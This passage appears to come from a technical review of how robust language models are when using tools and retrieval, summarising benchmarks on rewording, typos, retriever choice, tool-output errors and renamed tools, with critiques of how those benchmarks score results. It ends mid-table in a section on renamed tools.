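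Larger commercial models have a similar problem. For each model, Zeng and colleagues divided GSM8K problems into easy ones, which the model usually solved without tools, and hard ones, which it usually failed. Gemini 3 averaged 0.86 tool calls per problem on the easy problems and 0.88 on the hard ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 made fewer calls on the hard problems (0.33) than on the easy ones (0.44). GPT-5.2 called tools twice as often on the hard problems, but still only 0.20 times per problem.

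Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, compared three policies on 500 requests to describe people, places and other subjects from real conversations: never search the web, always search, or let the model decide. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 for factual accuracy without searching and 0.86 when it always searched. When it decided for itself, it searched on 32% of requests and scored 0.85. Choosing the better of its answers with and without a search for each request, in hindsight, would have scored 0.94, with searches on 39% of requests. Some of that gap is probably luck, since GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run and picking the better of two scores favours lucky ones. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B more clearly missed a benefit from searching. It never chose to search and scored 0.70, but it scored 0.83 when it had to search every time.

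## Does looking facts up protect against rewording and unfamiliar questions?

Looking facts up helps a model most when a question is about something it never learned, but it gives little protection against rewording. A document can supply a fact missing from the training data, but the search depends on how the question is worded, so a typo or a paraphrase can bring back different documents. In the most direct test of this, models lost about twice as large a share of their accuracy to rewording when they answered from search results as when they answered from memory.

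### How a lookup works

A lookup starts with a query, which may be the user's question itself or a search phrase that the model writes. A program called a retriever compares the query with the documents in a collection and returns the best matches, often five. The model reads the question and these documents, then writes its answer. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation. In the simplest systems, the software runs one search for every question, so the model can't skip the search the way models skipped tool calls under some wordings of the molecule questions. However, the query still changes when the question is reworded.

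There are two main kinds of retriever. A word-matching retriever, such as the widely used BM25, scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. A vector retriever uses a neural network to turn the query and each document into long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It returns the documents whose lists are closest to the query's.

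Word-matching and vector retrievers can react differently to the same change. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses the query "when does the cannes film festival take place", in which a typo turns "take" into "takr". A word-matching retriever loses one unimportant word and can still match "cannes" and "festival". A vector retriever converts the whole query into numbers, including the typo, which is rare in its training data, so the typo may move the query closer to other documents.

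A much longer version of the question describes a renowned event that draws filmmakers and actors to a picturesque city. The added words raise a word-matching retriever's scores for documents about other actors and cities, while the longer question's vector may still be close to the original's. Perçin and colleagues found this pattern, with vector retrievers handling added words better and word matching handling typos better.

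A paraphrase can also remove the word that matters most for the search. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search for who owns Instagram, which may miss a document that says Meta acquired it.

### Rare and recent facts

The case for looking facts up is strongest under distribution shift, when people ask about things that were rare in the training data or happened after it was collected. In 2022, Alex Mallen and colleagues published PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works that vary widely in popularity. They found that retrieving documents helped models answer questions about rare subjects but could hurt them on popular ones, because an unhelpful document could cause a model to get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly on its own.

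To test models on recent facts, Tu Vu and colleagues made FreshQA, a set of 600 questions grouped by how quickly their answers change. People keep the answers up to date. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same groups for 254 harder questions, written so that a web search would return conflicting or unhelpful pages. The next table shows the accuracy of three models on these questions.

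| Model | Search | Answer never changes | Changes over several years | Changes within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 21.5% | 18.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 17.7% | 24.3% | 17.2% |
| o3-mini | No | 20.3% | 12.6% | 3.1% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 12.7% | 10.8% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 32.9% | 24.3% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 15.2% | 9.9% | 7.8% |

Without search, GPT-4.1 was 19.9 points less accurate on fast-changing facts than on permanent ones. Search narrowed the gap to half a point, mostly because GPT-4.1 answered about 11 of the 64 fast-changing questions correctly instead of one. The rest of the narrowing came from a loss of about three questions out of 79 on permanent facts, which could be chance.

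DeepSeek-R1's accuracy gap between old and new facts also shrank, from 26.7 to 7.4 points, but mainly because it did worse on permanent facts. With search, it answered only about one more fast-changing question correctly and lost about 14 of its 26 correct answers on permanent facts. Its accuracy over all 254 questions fell from 22.4% to 11.0%, so looking only at the gap would wrongly suggest that search had made it more robust.

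Stronger models gained much more. GPT-5 rose from 37.8% to 63.8% with search, and the smaller GPT-5-mini rose from 16.9% to 60.2%. On the 111 hardest questions, GPT-5 rose from 15.3% to 43.2%. However, the GPT-5 models and GPT-4.1 used ChatGPT's own search, while the researchers put Google results into the prompts for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Part of the difference between the models could therefore come from the search system.

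The way Pham and colleagues chose the questions also makes search look less useful than it usually is. They kept a question among the hardest 111 only if several models, including GPT-4.1 with browsing, failed it in all of 10 to 15 attempts. But they tested GPT-5 after publishing the questions, so it might have found some answers online. All these models date from 2025, so the scores don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

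How much search helps thus depends on what the model already knows, and GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing from it on Wu and colleagues' requests.

### What rewording does to a search

In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models with and without retrieval. GPT-4o-mini rewrote questions to make them less formal, harder to read or more polite. Software added typos to other questions, or translated them into Afrikaans and back. On PopQA, these changes caused an average relative drop in accuracy of 22.53% with retrieval and 10.78% without it. Informal wording hardly affected the models when they answered from memory, so most of its effect with retrieval probably came through the search.

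A model that retrieves documents can have a larger relative drop in accuracy when questions are reworded and still do better than it would without them. Suppose a model can answer 30 of 100 questions from memory and 55 with retrieval. If rewording makes the search miss the documents for ten of the extra 25, accuracy falls to 45%, a relative drop of 18%. That is still better than the 30% it gets from memory, but many of its answers now depend on finding the right document, which rewording can prevent.

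Some of the losses on other datasets come from the scoring. Cao and colleagues mainly checked whether the expected answer appeared in the model's output, but for one large model, Qwen2.5-72B, they also used GPT-5-mini as a judge. On MS MARCO, a set of real search-engine queries, informal wording lowered Qwen's accuracy by 20.7% with answer matching but only 4.1% with the judge. This suggests that many of the lost answers were correct but worded differently, a problem Hua and colleagues had also found in tests without tools. On PopQA, which the main comparison uses, the drops were 10.7% and 11.8%, and this close agreement supports that comparison.

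Translating questions into Afrikaans and back lowered accuracy the most, by about a third on PopQA. The translation may have changed the meaning of some questions. In one example, it turned "HMS Blankney" into "HMS Blankey", and a misspelt name can ruin a search that depends on it. Annotators checked a sample of the rewrites and found that 87% to 100% kept their meaning, depending on the type of change.

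A larger model helped with some changes but not others. On PopQA, Qwen2.5-3B lost 22.4% of its accuracy when the wording was harder to read, and Qwen2.5-72B lost 16.3%. After translation, both lost about a third. A larger model may make better use of the documents it receives, but in these systems it did not affect which documents the retriever returned.

The choice of retriever also mattered. On MS MARCO, informal wording lowered recall by 40.4% for Contriever, a vector retriever, and by 15.6% for ModernBERT, a newer one. Recall here measures how well the top five results cover the answer. Query length alone doesn't explain the losses, because politeness made queries longer but did the least harm on average, while translation did a great deal of harm and barely changed their length.

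The right document was often still in the results, but further down. Typos lowered Contriever's recall by 22.2% when it returned five passages and by 12.0% when it returned 100. A reranker, a slower model that rereads and reorders the retriever's candidates, can help. It improved recall by 16.6% for reworded questions and 7.4% for the originals, and answers by 8.5% and 1.8% respectively. Results for the reworded questions were still worse than for the originals, since a reranker can't recover a document that the retriever didn't return.

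Another method, HyDE, has a model write an imaginary passage that answers the question, then searches with that passage. This improved ModernBERT's recall by an average of 2.6% for most kinds of rewording, but recall fell by 11% for translated questions and 5.4% for the original questions. One possible reason is that when a question misspells a ship's name, the imaginary passage can lead the search even further from the right passage.

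### When the right document arrives

Perçin and colleagues measured each part of the system separately to distinguish search errors from reading errors. They tested four retrievers and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered from memory, with only the right documents, or with whatever the retriever found. Giving the models the right documents is like supplying the report in the experiment on molecules.

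Typos did the most damage when the models answered from memory. When the models had the right documents, they mostly recovered, especially if only 10% of the words contained typos. Retrieval can thus protect the last step, in which the model reads the question and writes an answer, but only if the search finds the right documents. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the whole system's accuracy rose and fell with the retriever's.

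Rewording sometimes hurt the model more than the search. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, extra words and vague wording hardly affected the vector retrievers, yet the models gave many more wrong answers. Perçin and colleagues compared the drops in performance question by question for one retriever and one model. With extra words on BioASQ, the whole system's drops had a correlation of 0.35 with the model's drops when it was given the right documents, but only 0.05 with the retriever's. With heavy typos on Natural Questions, the correlation was 0.03 with the model's drops and 0.40 with the retriever's. None of these correlations is strong, so they give only a rough idea of which part to repair.

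Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RARE*, also found that the right document is not always enough. They tested nine models on questions about finance, economics and public policy. When given the right document but a question with typos, synonyms, new grammar or irrelevant additions, the models scored between 0.549 and 0.645 for robustness, where 1 is perfect. A model gets no credit if it would also have failed the original question, so a low score can mean that the questions were hard rather than that the rewording did harm.

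Every model scored lower, between 0.363 and 0.506, when the researchers changed the documents instead. But some of those documents no longer contained the answer, and a model that did not know the answer had to say that the information was missing. This is a different task from answering a reworded question. Sukmin Cho and colleagues' *Typos that Broke the RAG's Back* (2024) likewise put errors into documents rather than questions.

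### Field names in a database

A text search can succeed with an imperfect query, but a database query often needs the exact name of a field. Otani and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. A model may choose the right steps to answer it, but the call fails if the model uses the field name "employees" and the database stores the number under "employee_counts". People rarely know the field names, so the model has to translate their words into the names the database uses.

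Soft matching can repair such a call. In Otani and colleagues' system, software uses vectors to find field names similar to the requested one, and GPT-4.1-mini checks whether any of them fits. If none does, the tool returns the ten closest names so the model can try again. The researchers tested four models on four sets of database questions, then switched soft matching off.

| Questions | Change in accuracy without soft matching, in points |
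|---|---|
| KQA Pro | −1.4 to +1.2 |
| WebQSP | −1.3 to +1.1 |
| GrailQA | −10.2 to −1.1 |
| GraphQ | −17.8 to −4.8 |

Soft matching made almost no difference on two of the four sets. The prompt included ten worked examples similar to the current question, which may have shown the model many of the names it needed. On GraphQ, every model lost accuracy without soft matching. The experiment did not reword the questions, so it measures how much the system relies on soft matching, not how much accuracy would fall if the questions were paraphrased. Soft matching would probably matter more if a paraphrase moved the user's words further from the field names.

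Otani and colleagues also tested whether a model copes better with failed calls when it chooses one call at a time, seeing each result before the next, or when it plans all the calls in advance and replans only after a failure. The choice made little difference for most models, but without soft matching on GraphQ, Gemini 3 Flash lost 17.8 points when it worked step by step and 7.8 when it planned ahead.

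One reason may be that Gemini often repeated calls. Even with soft matching on, it repeated a call with the same arguments on 35.8% of GraphQ questions when it worked step by step, and on none when it planned ahead. It also repeated calls in a test with text search, where a query about the occupations of the director John Schlesinger failed and it sent the same query again. When it planned ahead, it reworded the query and added that he was an English film director.

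### Does searching again help?

A model that can search repeatedly could recover from a bad first query by trying other words when the results are unhelpful. But its later queries still depend on how it interpreted the question, so an early mistake could carry over. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, used the BM25 retriever to compare one fixed search with Search-o1, a method in which the model decides during its reasoning whether to search and what to search for.

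The table shows results for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on original and misspelt questions. The misspellings were severe. One question began "Who is ght childer ar the directer".

| Questions | One search: original / misspelt | Drop | Repeated search: original / misspelt | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 28.8% / 17.1% | 11.7 points (41%) | 38.2% / 29.2% | 9.0 points (24%) |
| TriviaQA | 65.9% / 57.9% | 8.0 points (12%) | 77.6% / 72.0% | 5.6 points (7%) |
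| 2Wiki | 28.6% / 16.7% | 11.9 points (42%) | 62.2% / 49.0% | 13.2 points (21%) |
| HotpotQA | 28.7% / 21.1% | 7.6 points (26%) | 60.2% / 51.7% | 8.5 points (14%) |
| MuSiQue | 6.5% / 3.9% | 2.6 points (40%) | 33.8% / 24.0% | 9.8 points (29%) |

(A sixth set, Natural Questions, gave an erratic result. With repeated search, accuracy was 6.1 points higher on misspelt questions than on the originals, but the score on the originals varied widely between runs.)

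When questions were misspelt, QwQ lost a smaller share of its accuracy with repeated search than with one search on all five sets. In percentage points, it lost less with repeated search on the first two sets but more on the other three, which require combining several facts. Repeated search was still much more accurate. On all five sets, QwQ answered more misspelt questions correctly with repeated search than original questions with one search.

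This advantage may come partly from longer reasoning as well as from the extra searches. Search-o1 lets the model reason at length, and QwQ wrote an average of about 4,700 tokens per question on 2Wiki. Longer reasoning could help a model work out what a misspelt question means even if it never changed a query. To separate the two effects, the experimenters would have to let the model reason for just as long with only one search.

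Repeated search does not help every model. On the original 2Wiki questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.1% with one search and 20.6% with repeated search. Misspellings lowered its score by 17.5 points with one search and by 3.3 with repeated search. The second drop was smaller largely because the model had fewer correct answers to lose. We saw the same problem with models that seemed less sensitive to distractors when they had a calculator.

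Rewording by people can also make searches fail. Jang and colleagues asked 12 volunteers to put 600 questions into their own words. One question was whether the director of *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert* or the director of *Harvest: 3,000 Years* was born earlier. QwQ's first two queries were almost the same for the original and reworded versions. From the third query on, the searches for the reworded version found nothing useful, and in the fourth QwQ looked for a Korean film, although *Harvest: 3,000 Years* is Ethiopian. Across the human rewrites, queries that differed more from the original ones tended to find the right documents less often, with a moderate correlation of −0.35.

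The rewrites also affected whether the model searched. For up to 55% of questions, depending on the dataset, at least one of two human rewrites changed that decision. On SQuAD, the rate was still 44.6% when the researchers turned off random sampling, so random word choice does not explain it. Letting the model decide when to search therefore brings back the problem of skipped calls, which searching for every question avoids.

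*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) measured how well agents recover from a failed search of a document collection, although it did not reword the questions. People found the right document with their first query about 80% of the time, and the best agent, Gemini 3 Pro, about 70%. When the first query failed, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went on to find the document in more than 90% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56%, and GPT-4.1 Nano in only 12%. The strongest of these models would therefore have a good chance of finding the document even if a rewording caused the first search to fail.

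Recovery is harder when the task requires many documents instead of one. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tested agents on finding papers that could inspire a new research project. About half of the right papers never appeared in an agent's searches. The first search, which used the question exactly as written, returned about two-thirds of those that did appear, so the original wording still mattered a great deal for this task.

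Agents that search more are not necessarily more robust. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that agents that searched more tended to be less accurate. The weakest, gpt-oss-120b, searched about 32 times per question and answered 38.0% correctly, while the strongest, GLM 5.1, searched about 11 times. The extra searches may not have caused the lower accuracy, since an agent that has not found the answer has a reason to keep looking.

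Some apparent repetition in that study came from a formatting error, not the choice of words. The agent Tongyi-DR wrote its queries as a list, but the search tool accepted only a single piece of text, so it rejected about 11% of the agent's calls. When the researchers excluded the rejected calls, the share of searches that repeated the previous query fell from 4.8% to 1.5%.

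## Which step of a tool call breaks most easily?

Reading the result seems to be the step that breaks most easily. In benchmarks that disturb one step of a tool call at a time, models lost the most accuracy when the tool returned damaged or incomplete output. They lost little when someone reworded the request without changing its meaning. But the ranking depends on which disturbances the researchers chose and how they scored the calls. Some of the largest losses come from scoring sensible behaviour as a failure.

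### When an equivalent argument counts as wrong

In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) started with 200 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calls. They had a language model reword each request while keeping details such as prices and dates. In a separate test, they left the requests unchanged but gave the models being tested extra tools that did related jobs, which raised the average number of tools from 2.7 to 5.6. A script compared each call with an answer key, without running the call.

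Rewording requests lowered accuracy by 8% to 19%, and adding extra tools lowered it by 1% to 8%. One request was for the humidity in "Miami,Florida" over the next seven days. The reworded version changed the city to "Miami,FL", and models put "Miami, FL" in the location argument. The answer key listed only "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL", so the script marked the call as wrong. The script would have accepted "FL" alone, although that refers to the whole state.

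Mismatched argument values accounted for 70% to 90% of the errors on reworded requests, and Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor attribute most of the loss to the way the calls were marked. The results for Llama-3.1-70B fit this explanation. The model failed seven of the 200 original requests and 35 of the reworded ones. If 70% to 90% of those 35 failures were mismatches, roughly four to ten others remain, which is about as many as on the original requests. But nobody marked the calls again with a more lenient test, so some of the mismatches may be real mistakes.

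Strict marking is sometimes realistic, because a real tool may also reject an equivalent value. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a bug report about a tool whose description gave "1h ago" as a default time. Models sent exactly that text, but the tool could parse only forms such as "-1h".

The marking explains less of the loss from extra tools. When asked for Manchester United's Premier League ranking, one model called a tool that returns the whole league table instead of one that returns the team's position. This might not matter in practice, since the model could find the team in the table. Other failures were clearer, such as making two calls where one was needed. With extra tools, models also got a few requests right that they had failed before, and the losses are net of these gains.

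### Twenty-two disturbances

Zhou and colleagues took 199 requests from five existing benchmarks and changed them in 22 ways, most of which they traced to bug reports about real software. In one report, a program copied a user's typo into the name of a tool and crashed. They tested 20 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's o4-mini. Accuracy on the original requests ranged from 52% to 78%. The table shows the average drop in accuracy across the 21 models.

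| Disturbance | Example | Average drop, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Typos in the request | "Find teh type of gene mutaiton" | 8 |
| Paraphrased request | "Identify the kind of gene mutation" | 2 |
| Paraphrased descriptions of tools or arguments | "Name of the game" becomes "Title of the game" | less than 1 |
| Related tools | A tool that predicts a mutation's effect, beside the one that finds its type | 9 |
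| A second tool with the same name (five types) | Two calendar tools called AddAgenda | 15 to 19 |
| Advertised cost or speed, neutral names | The user wants the cheapest tool and can have AddAgenda or AddAgenda_1 | 25 to 26 |
| Advertised cost or speed, misleading names | A tool name ends in "_Budget", but its description lists a higher cost | 35 to 37 |
| Abbreviated copy that counts as the right tool | cou_info.cap beside country_info.capital | 54 to 57 |
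| Malformed response | The tool's output is unreadable | 14 |
| Timeout | The tool doesn't answer in time | 15 |
| Server error | The service fails to handle the call | 23 |
| Response that violates the schema | The output has extra or missing fields | 30 |
| Rate limit | The service has received too many requests | 43 |
| Rejected credentials | The login details are invalid or have expired | 49 |

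Zhou and colleagues combine these results into four categories. Changes to the text that a model reads before calling a tool lowered scores by less than 5 points, and confusing sets of tools lowered them by 10 to 20. Misleading metadata (information about a tool, such as its cost) lowered scores by about 40 points, and errors during execution by about 30. The figure for text is an average over the first three rows of the table, and typos did more harm than that average.

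Paraphrasing the request did much less damage here than in the earlier study. Zhou and colleagues summarise that study's losses as 13% to 19%, but this range covers only its open models; Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 8%. The damage was probably smaller here because Zhou and colleagues' instructions for paraphrasing ruled out any change to places, names, numbers and dates, so "Miami, Florida" could not become "Miami, FL".

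Even a harmless paraphrase of a tool's description can change a single answer. In one task, a user wants to book a meeting with all Tencent employees who are not travelling, and the only useful tool lists the company's members. With the original description, a small model called that tool, which was the expected answer. After a paraphrase, it made no call and responded that the tool could not filter people by travel, which was equally true with the original description.

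### Choosing between two similar tools

In most of the metadata tests, the user asks for the cheapest or fastest option, and the model has to choose between two similar tools by comparing their descriptions. Models often chose by name instead, picking a tool that sounded cheap even though its description listed a higher cost. With neutral names, the drop was about ten points smaller.

The two tests with abbreviated names are harder to defend. In one example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil. The original tool, country_info.capital, is still available, but the answer key now accepts only a copy called cou_info.cap, so a model that called the original tool with "Brazil" got no credit. Zhou and colleagues regard this as a bias towards familiar names, but nothing in the request gives a reason to prefer the copy.

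Without the two abbreviation tests, the average drop from misleading metadata is 31 points instead of 41. The difference is larger for o4-mini, the only proprietary model in the study. It lost about 60 points on each of those two tests and 10 to 16 on each of the other four, so excluding the abbreviation tests reduces its average drop from 33 points to 13.

The remaining figures are also uncertain. Each metadata test contained about 116 tasks on average, but the drop is measured from accuracy on all 199. If the tasks in a test were harder or easier than the rest, the measured drop includes that difference. This could explain why MUA-RL-32B, a model trained to use tools, seemed to do up to six points better when two tools had the same name. Zhou and colleagues suggest instead that the duplicate helped the model tell the tools apart.

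### Errors during execution

To test how models handle errors, Zhou and colleagues let the model make its first call and then sent it an error message instead of the result. The model earned credit only if it made the correct call in its one remaining turn. In one task, a user asked for a bank balance and supplied the token that identifies the account. ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B, a small model trained to use tools, made the right call. When that call timed out, the model asked the user for the token again instead of retrying.

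This model failed 808 times across the six kinds of error. It made no second call in 47% of these cases and a wrong one in the other 53%, typically to the same tool with a slightly different argument. When a timeout could recur up to three times, the model's success rate fell from 47.7% to 14.6%.

Zhou and colleagues describe the differences between kinds of error as small compared with the differences between models. However, the average drops range from 14 to 49 points, and the largest follow the error messages for which an immediate retry makes the least sense. A call that timed out may well succeed the second time, but a call with expired credentials will fail again. The user would probably want to know that the credentials have expired, yet a model that explained this instead of retrying scored zero.

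The model o4-mini lost between 4 and 10 points after malformed responses, timeouts and server errors, but more than 60 after rejected credentials or a rate limit. Much of the reported 30-point loss may therefore come from models stopping when it was reasonable to stop.

### Tracing a failure to its first cause

None of those disturbances changed the content of a successful result. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, did change it. They wrote 40 simple tools that always return the same result for the same arguments, and used 16 of them for tasks such as converting units and sorting lists. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, produced 15,456 outputs, of which 1,344 were for undisturbed tasks. The disturbances affected four parts of the process:

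- Tool descriptions: unfamiliar names, vaguer explanations, or neighbouring tools that look more alike.
- The request: indirect wording, missing details, distracting context or contradictory instructions.
- Execution: an unavailable service, conflicting results from several attempts, or vague error messages.
- The output: renamed fields, missing information, wrong values or several competing results.

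Each disturbance came in three strengths. The next table shows the average success rate of the seven models.

| What changes | Undisturbed | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | 99.4% | 99.5% | 91.9% | 84.1% |
| Request | 98.8% | 95.8% | 86.6% | 49.4% |
| Execution | 97.9% | 95.4% | 60.3% | 50.6% |
| Output | 95.5% | 62.0% | 52.8% | 21.6% |

Even the mildest changes to the output lowered scores by 33 points, more than twice as much as the strongest changes to tool descriptions. Every model scored lowest when the output was changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, averaging 56.8% over the three strengths of change. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the seven models, scored 75.0% even with unchanged output, compared with at least 97.9% on the other unchanged tasks, so the changes explain only part of its low scores.

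Missing information was the hardest change, with a success rate of 14.2%. A low score doesn't show that a model is fragile if the damaged output no longer contains the answer, so Zheng and colleagues asked a person to judge 60 of these cases. The person could recover at least part of the answer in all 20 light cases, 14 of the 20 medium ones and seven of the 20 heavy ones. Most of the heavy failures may therefore be weak evidence that the models are fragile.

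The light cases are better evidence, because none of the seven models solved 25 of the 48 light tasks. The comparison still favours the person somewhat, because partial answers counted as successes for the person but not for the models.

Each execution test required the model to judge whether the call had succeeded, whether a retry was worthwhile, what kind of failure had occurred and which result to keep. Models were right about retries 94.9% of the time but identified the correct final result only 73.8% of the time. They sometimes handled a plain failure better than a mixture of old and new partial results, which is one reason heavier disturbances did not always lower the score.

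Zheng and colleagues also tried to find out where each failure began. They divide a tool call into five stages: choosing the tool, understanding its schema, filling in the arguments, handling the output or error, and completing the whole task. A failure at one stage can look like a failure at a later one. For example, if a model chooses the wrong tool, its arguments will probably be wrong too, and a simple count would record the failure as an argument error.

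Their scoring program therefore first finds the visible error through a fixed series of checks, such as whether the model made a call, whether the format is valid and whether the call names the right tool. It then works backwards to the earliest stage that could have caused that error. By this rule, about 90% of the failures under disturbed descriptions or requests began when the model chose the wrong tool. The visible error differed from the original error in 64% of failures with disturbed execution, but in fewer than 1% with disturbed output.

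Some of this tidy pattern comes from the rule itself, because it relies on a list of the errors the researchers expected from each kind of disturbance. In one of two tests of the rule, they checked whether correcting the stage it had identified as the cause would have turned 98 failures into successes. It would have in 71 cases, but in none of the failures where execution was disturbed.

They also tried repairs on GPT-5.4 mini, which had solved 21 of 30 tasks with disturbed requests. Telling the model to reason step by step about the arguments left the score at 21, as expected if the real problem was the choice of tool. On 30 tasks with disturbed tool names and descriptions, adding familiar names beside the altered ones raised the score from 21 to 30. The rule seems useful for deciding what to repair, at least before the tool runs.

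### Two disturbances at once

Zheng and colleagues also combined disturbances in five pairs, such as tools that look alike followed by several competing results. At medium strength, average success was 88.7% under the less harmful disturbance of each pair alone, 62.1% under the more harmful one alone and 44.8% under both. At heavy strength, the figures were 72.2%, 29.2% and 20.0%.

At medium strength, the two disturbances together lowered the average by 53 points from 97.9% on undisturbed tasks, more than the 45-point sum of their separate losses. At heavy strength, they lowered it by 78 points, less than the 94-point sum, because one disturbance alone had already caused most tasks to fail. A developer who tests each disturbance separately could therefore overestimate or underestimate their combined effect.

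The largest extra losses came when competing results followed either similar tools or a contradictory request. In both cases, the model probably lacked a clear target by the time it had to choose a result. In two other combinations, success was slightly higher with both disturbances than with the more harmful one alone. Zheng and colleagues attribute this not to added robustness but possibly to scores that were already near the bottom, or to a clearer error message that made the case easier to recognise.

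These results cover only five of the possible pairs. The researchers left out combinations in which nearly every model failed, so the results don't represent the worst cases. Each average also uses only 16 tasks per model, pair and strength.

### Longer tasks

Most of these tests involve a single call, which gives the model little chance to correct a mistake. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) uses longer tasks. It adds noise to τ²-bench and VitaBench, two collections of simulated conversations in which an agent uses tools for a user. User noise includes ambiguous or contradictory instructions, irrelevant details and changes of topic. Tool noise includes failed calls and output that is incomplete, wrong, misleading or padded with irrelevant text.

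On τ²-bench, tool noise lowered scores by an average of 22 points and user noise by 7. On VitaBench, the losses were much closer, at 10 and 8 points. GPT-5.2, for instance, fell from 81% on τ²-bench to 61% with tool noise and 72% with user noise, but on VitaBench it fell from 53% to 45% with either kind of noise. The study's explanation for the greater harm from tool noise is that a model can often guess what an unclear request means but not what a failed tool would have returned. That is plausible, but the VitaBench results suggest that the size of the difference depends heavily on the task.

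The comparison between tool noise and user noise also depends on how the researchers made the noise. A language model wrote it, following a prompt that they had tuned to lower the performance of OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while keeping each task solvable. If the tuning worked better for tool noise than for user noise, it would make tools look like the weaker point. On τ²-bench, o3 lost 13 points to tool noise and 2 to user noise, less than most other models, so the noise also harmed models that the researchers had not used for tuning.

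Failed calls were the most harmful tool noise, and contradictory instructions were the most harmful user noise. Ambiguous instructions did little damage. Incomplete tool output was also relatively harmless, although missing information was the hardest disturbance in the single-call tests, possibly because an agent in a longer conversation can call the tool again or look for the information elsewhere. But the two studies removed different information, so this contrast doesn't prove that longer tasks are safer.

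Noise in the middle of a task harmed most models more than noise at the beginning or end. The researchers suggest that a model acts more cautiously at first, when it has little information, and has fewer choices left near the end. Tests that always place the error at the first call, as those by Zhou and colleagues do, may therefore miss the point at which an agent is most vulnerable.

### Why the rankings differ

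The two single-call benchmarks seem to contradict each other, but their results can both be true because they use the word "observations" differently. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models tolerate disturbed observations, by which they mean the requests and tool descriptions a model reads before it makes a call. Zheng and colleagues find that observations are the main weakness, but they use the word for the output a tool returns after the call.

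The studies also changed requests in different ways. Zhou and colleagues tried to preserve the meaning, and a language model that checked 50 of their paraphrased requests rated all of them as equivalent. Zheng and colleagues tested both mild and heavy changes, and the heavy ones included contradictions and missing details. Models lost only 3 points under the mild changes but almost 50 under the heavy ones. A model that is robust to rewording may therefore still fail when the request itself is unclear.

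The results for tool descriptions differ in a similar way. Descriptions caused large losses in Zhou and colleagues' tests because a second tool competed with the first and the user often cared about cost or speed. Zheng and colleagues mostly changed how tools looked without adding such a preference. Names and descriptions seem to do the most harm when a model has to use them to choose between two tools that could both do the job.

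The two tests also mark responses to errors differently. Zheng and colleagues hold that a model should usually not retry after being refused permission, and they give credit for recognising this. Zhou and colleagues give credit only for making another call, even after a message that the credentials are invalid. A model that stops after such errors could therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

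None of these four studies ran the same tasks without tools, so their results can show which steps are weak, but not whether tools make a model less reliable overall. Many of the tasks can't be tested that way, because a model cannot add a lunch to someone's calendar without access to the calendar. But it could name the capital of Brazil from memory, and a model that lost credit for calling a different but equivalent tool to the one expected might have answered correctly without a tool.

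## What happens when tools are renamed, redescribed or updated?

Recent models cope fairly well when a developer renames a tool's arguments or rewords its description. They make more mistakes when they also have access to another tool with a similar description. A single sentence in a description can determine which of two otherwise identical tools they call.

These changes matter because a model sees only a tool's description, never the program behind it. A developer can rewrite the description without changing the program, just as a user can reword a question without changing its answer. Even before any changes, descriptions vary widely. *Multi-Field Tool Retrieval* (2026) gives examples from five collections of tools. Some entries specify inputs and outputs in detail, others contain only a summary or a code snippet, and some omit the arguments.

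### Three changes to one tool

The get_weather tool from the San Francisco example receives a location and returns a temperature of 15. Suppose its developer makes three changes to the tool while the weather service stays the same.

The developer starts by renaming the tool fetch_conditions. A model that reads the new description will probably still call the tool, because the description still mentions the current weather. But the old name may remain in other text, such as a worked example in the prompt or a note that an agent saved last week. If the model copies the old name, the application finds no such tool and returns an error. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that agents that store records of past calls will accumulate invalid ones as tools change, and that developers rarely check these records against current schemas.

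Next, suppose the argument "location" is renamed "place". If "place" is required, a call that still uses "location" fails the schema check before anything runs. But if "place" is optional and the software ignores arguments it doesn't recognise, the service may return the weather for a default city without an error.

Finally, the result now has separate sections for today and tomorrow, each with its own temperature, instead of one temperature. No check on the call can catch this, because the call is correct. A model that reads the result may report the right temperature or tomorrow's. A script that looks for the temperature in its old place won't find it, and will either stop with an error or pass on an empty value, depending on how the developer wrote it.

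### Scrambled names and swapped names

An early test of such changes came in January 2024 from Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RoTBench*. They took 105 requests and changed the names of tools and arguments at four levels of noise:

- Slight noise adds, removes or replaces characters in a name.
- Medium noise reverses a name or replaces it with a random string.
- Heavy noise shuffles the names among the tools, so that a tool may carry the name of one that does a different job. It also shuffles argument names and adds new required arguments.
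- Union noise combines a change to tool names with a change to arguments.

The table shows how often three of the six models, and people, chose the right tool.

| Noise | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo | NexusRaven-13B-v2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 75.2% | 73.3% | 88.6% |
| Slight | 77.1% | 59.0% | 76.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 84.3% | 69.5% | 72.4% | 88.6% |
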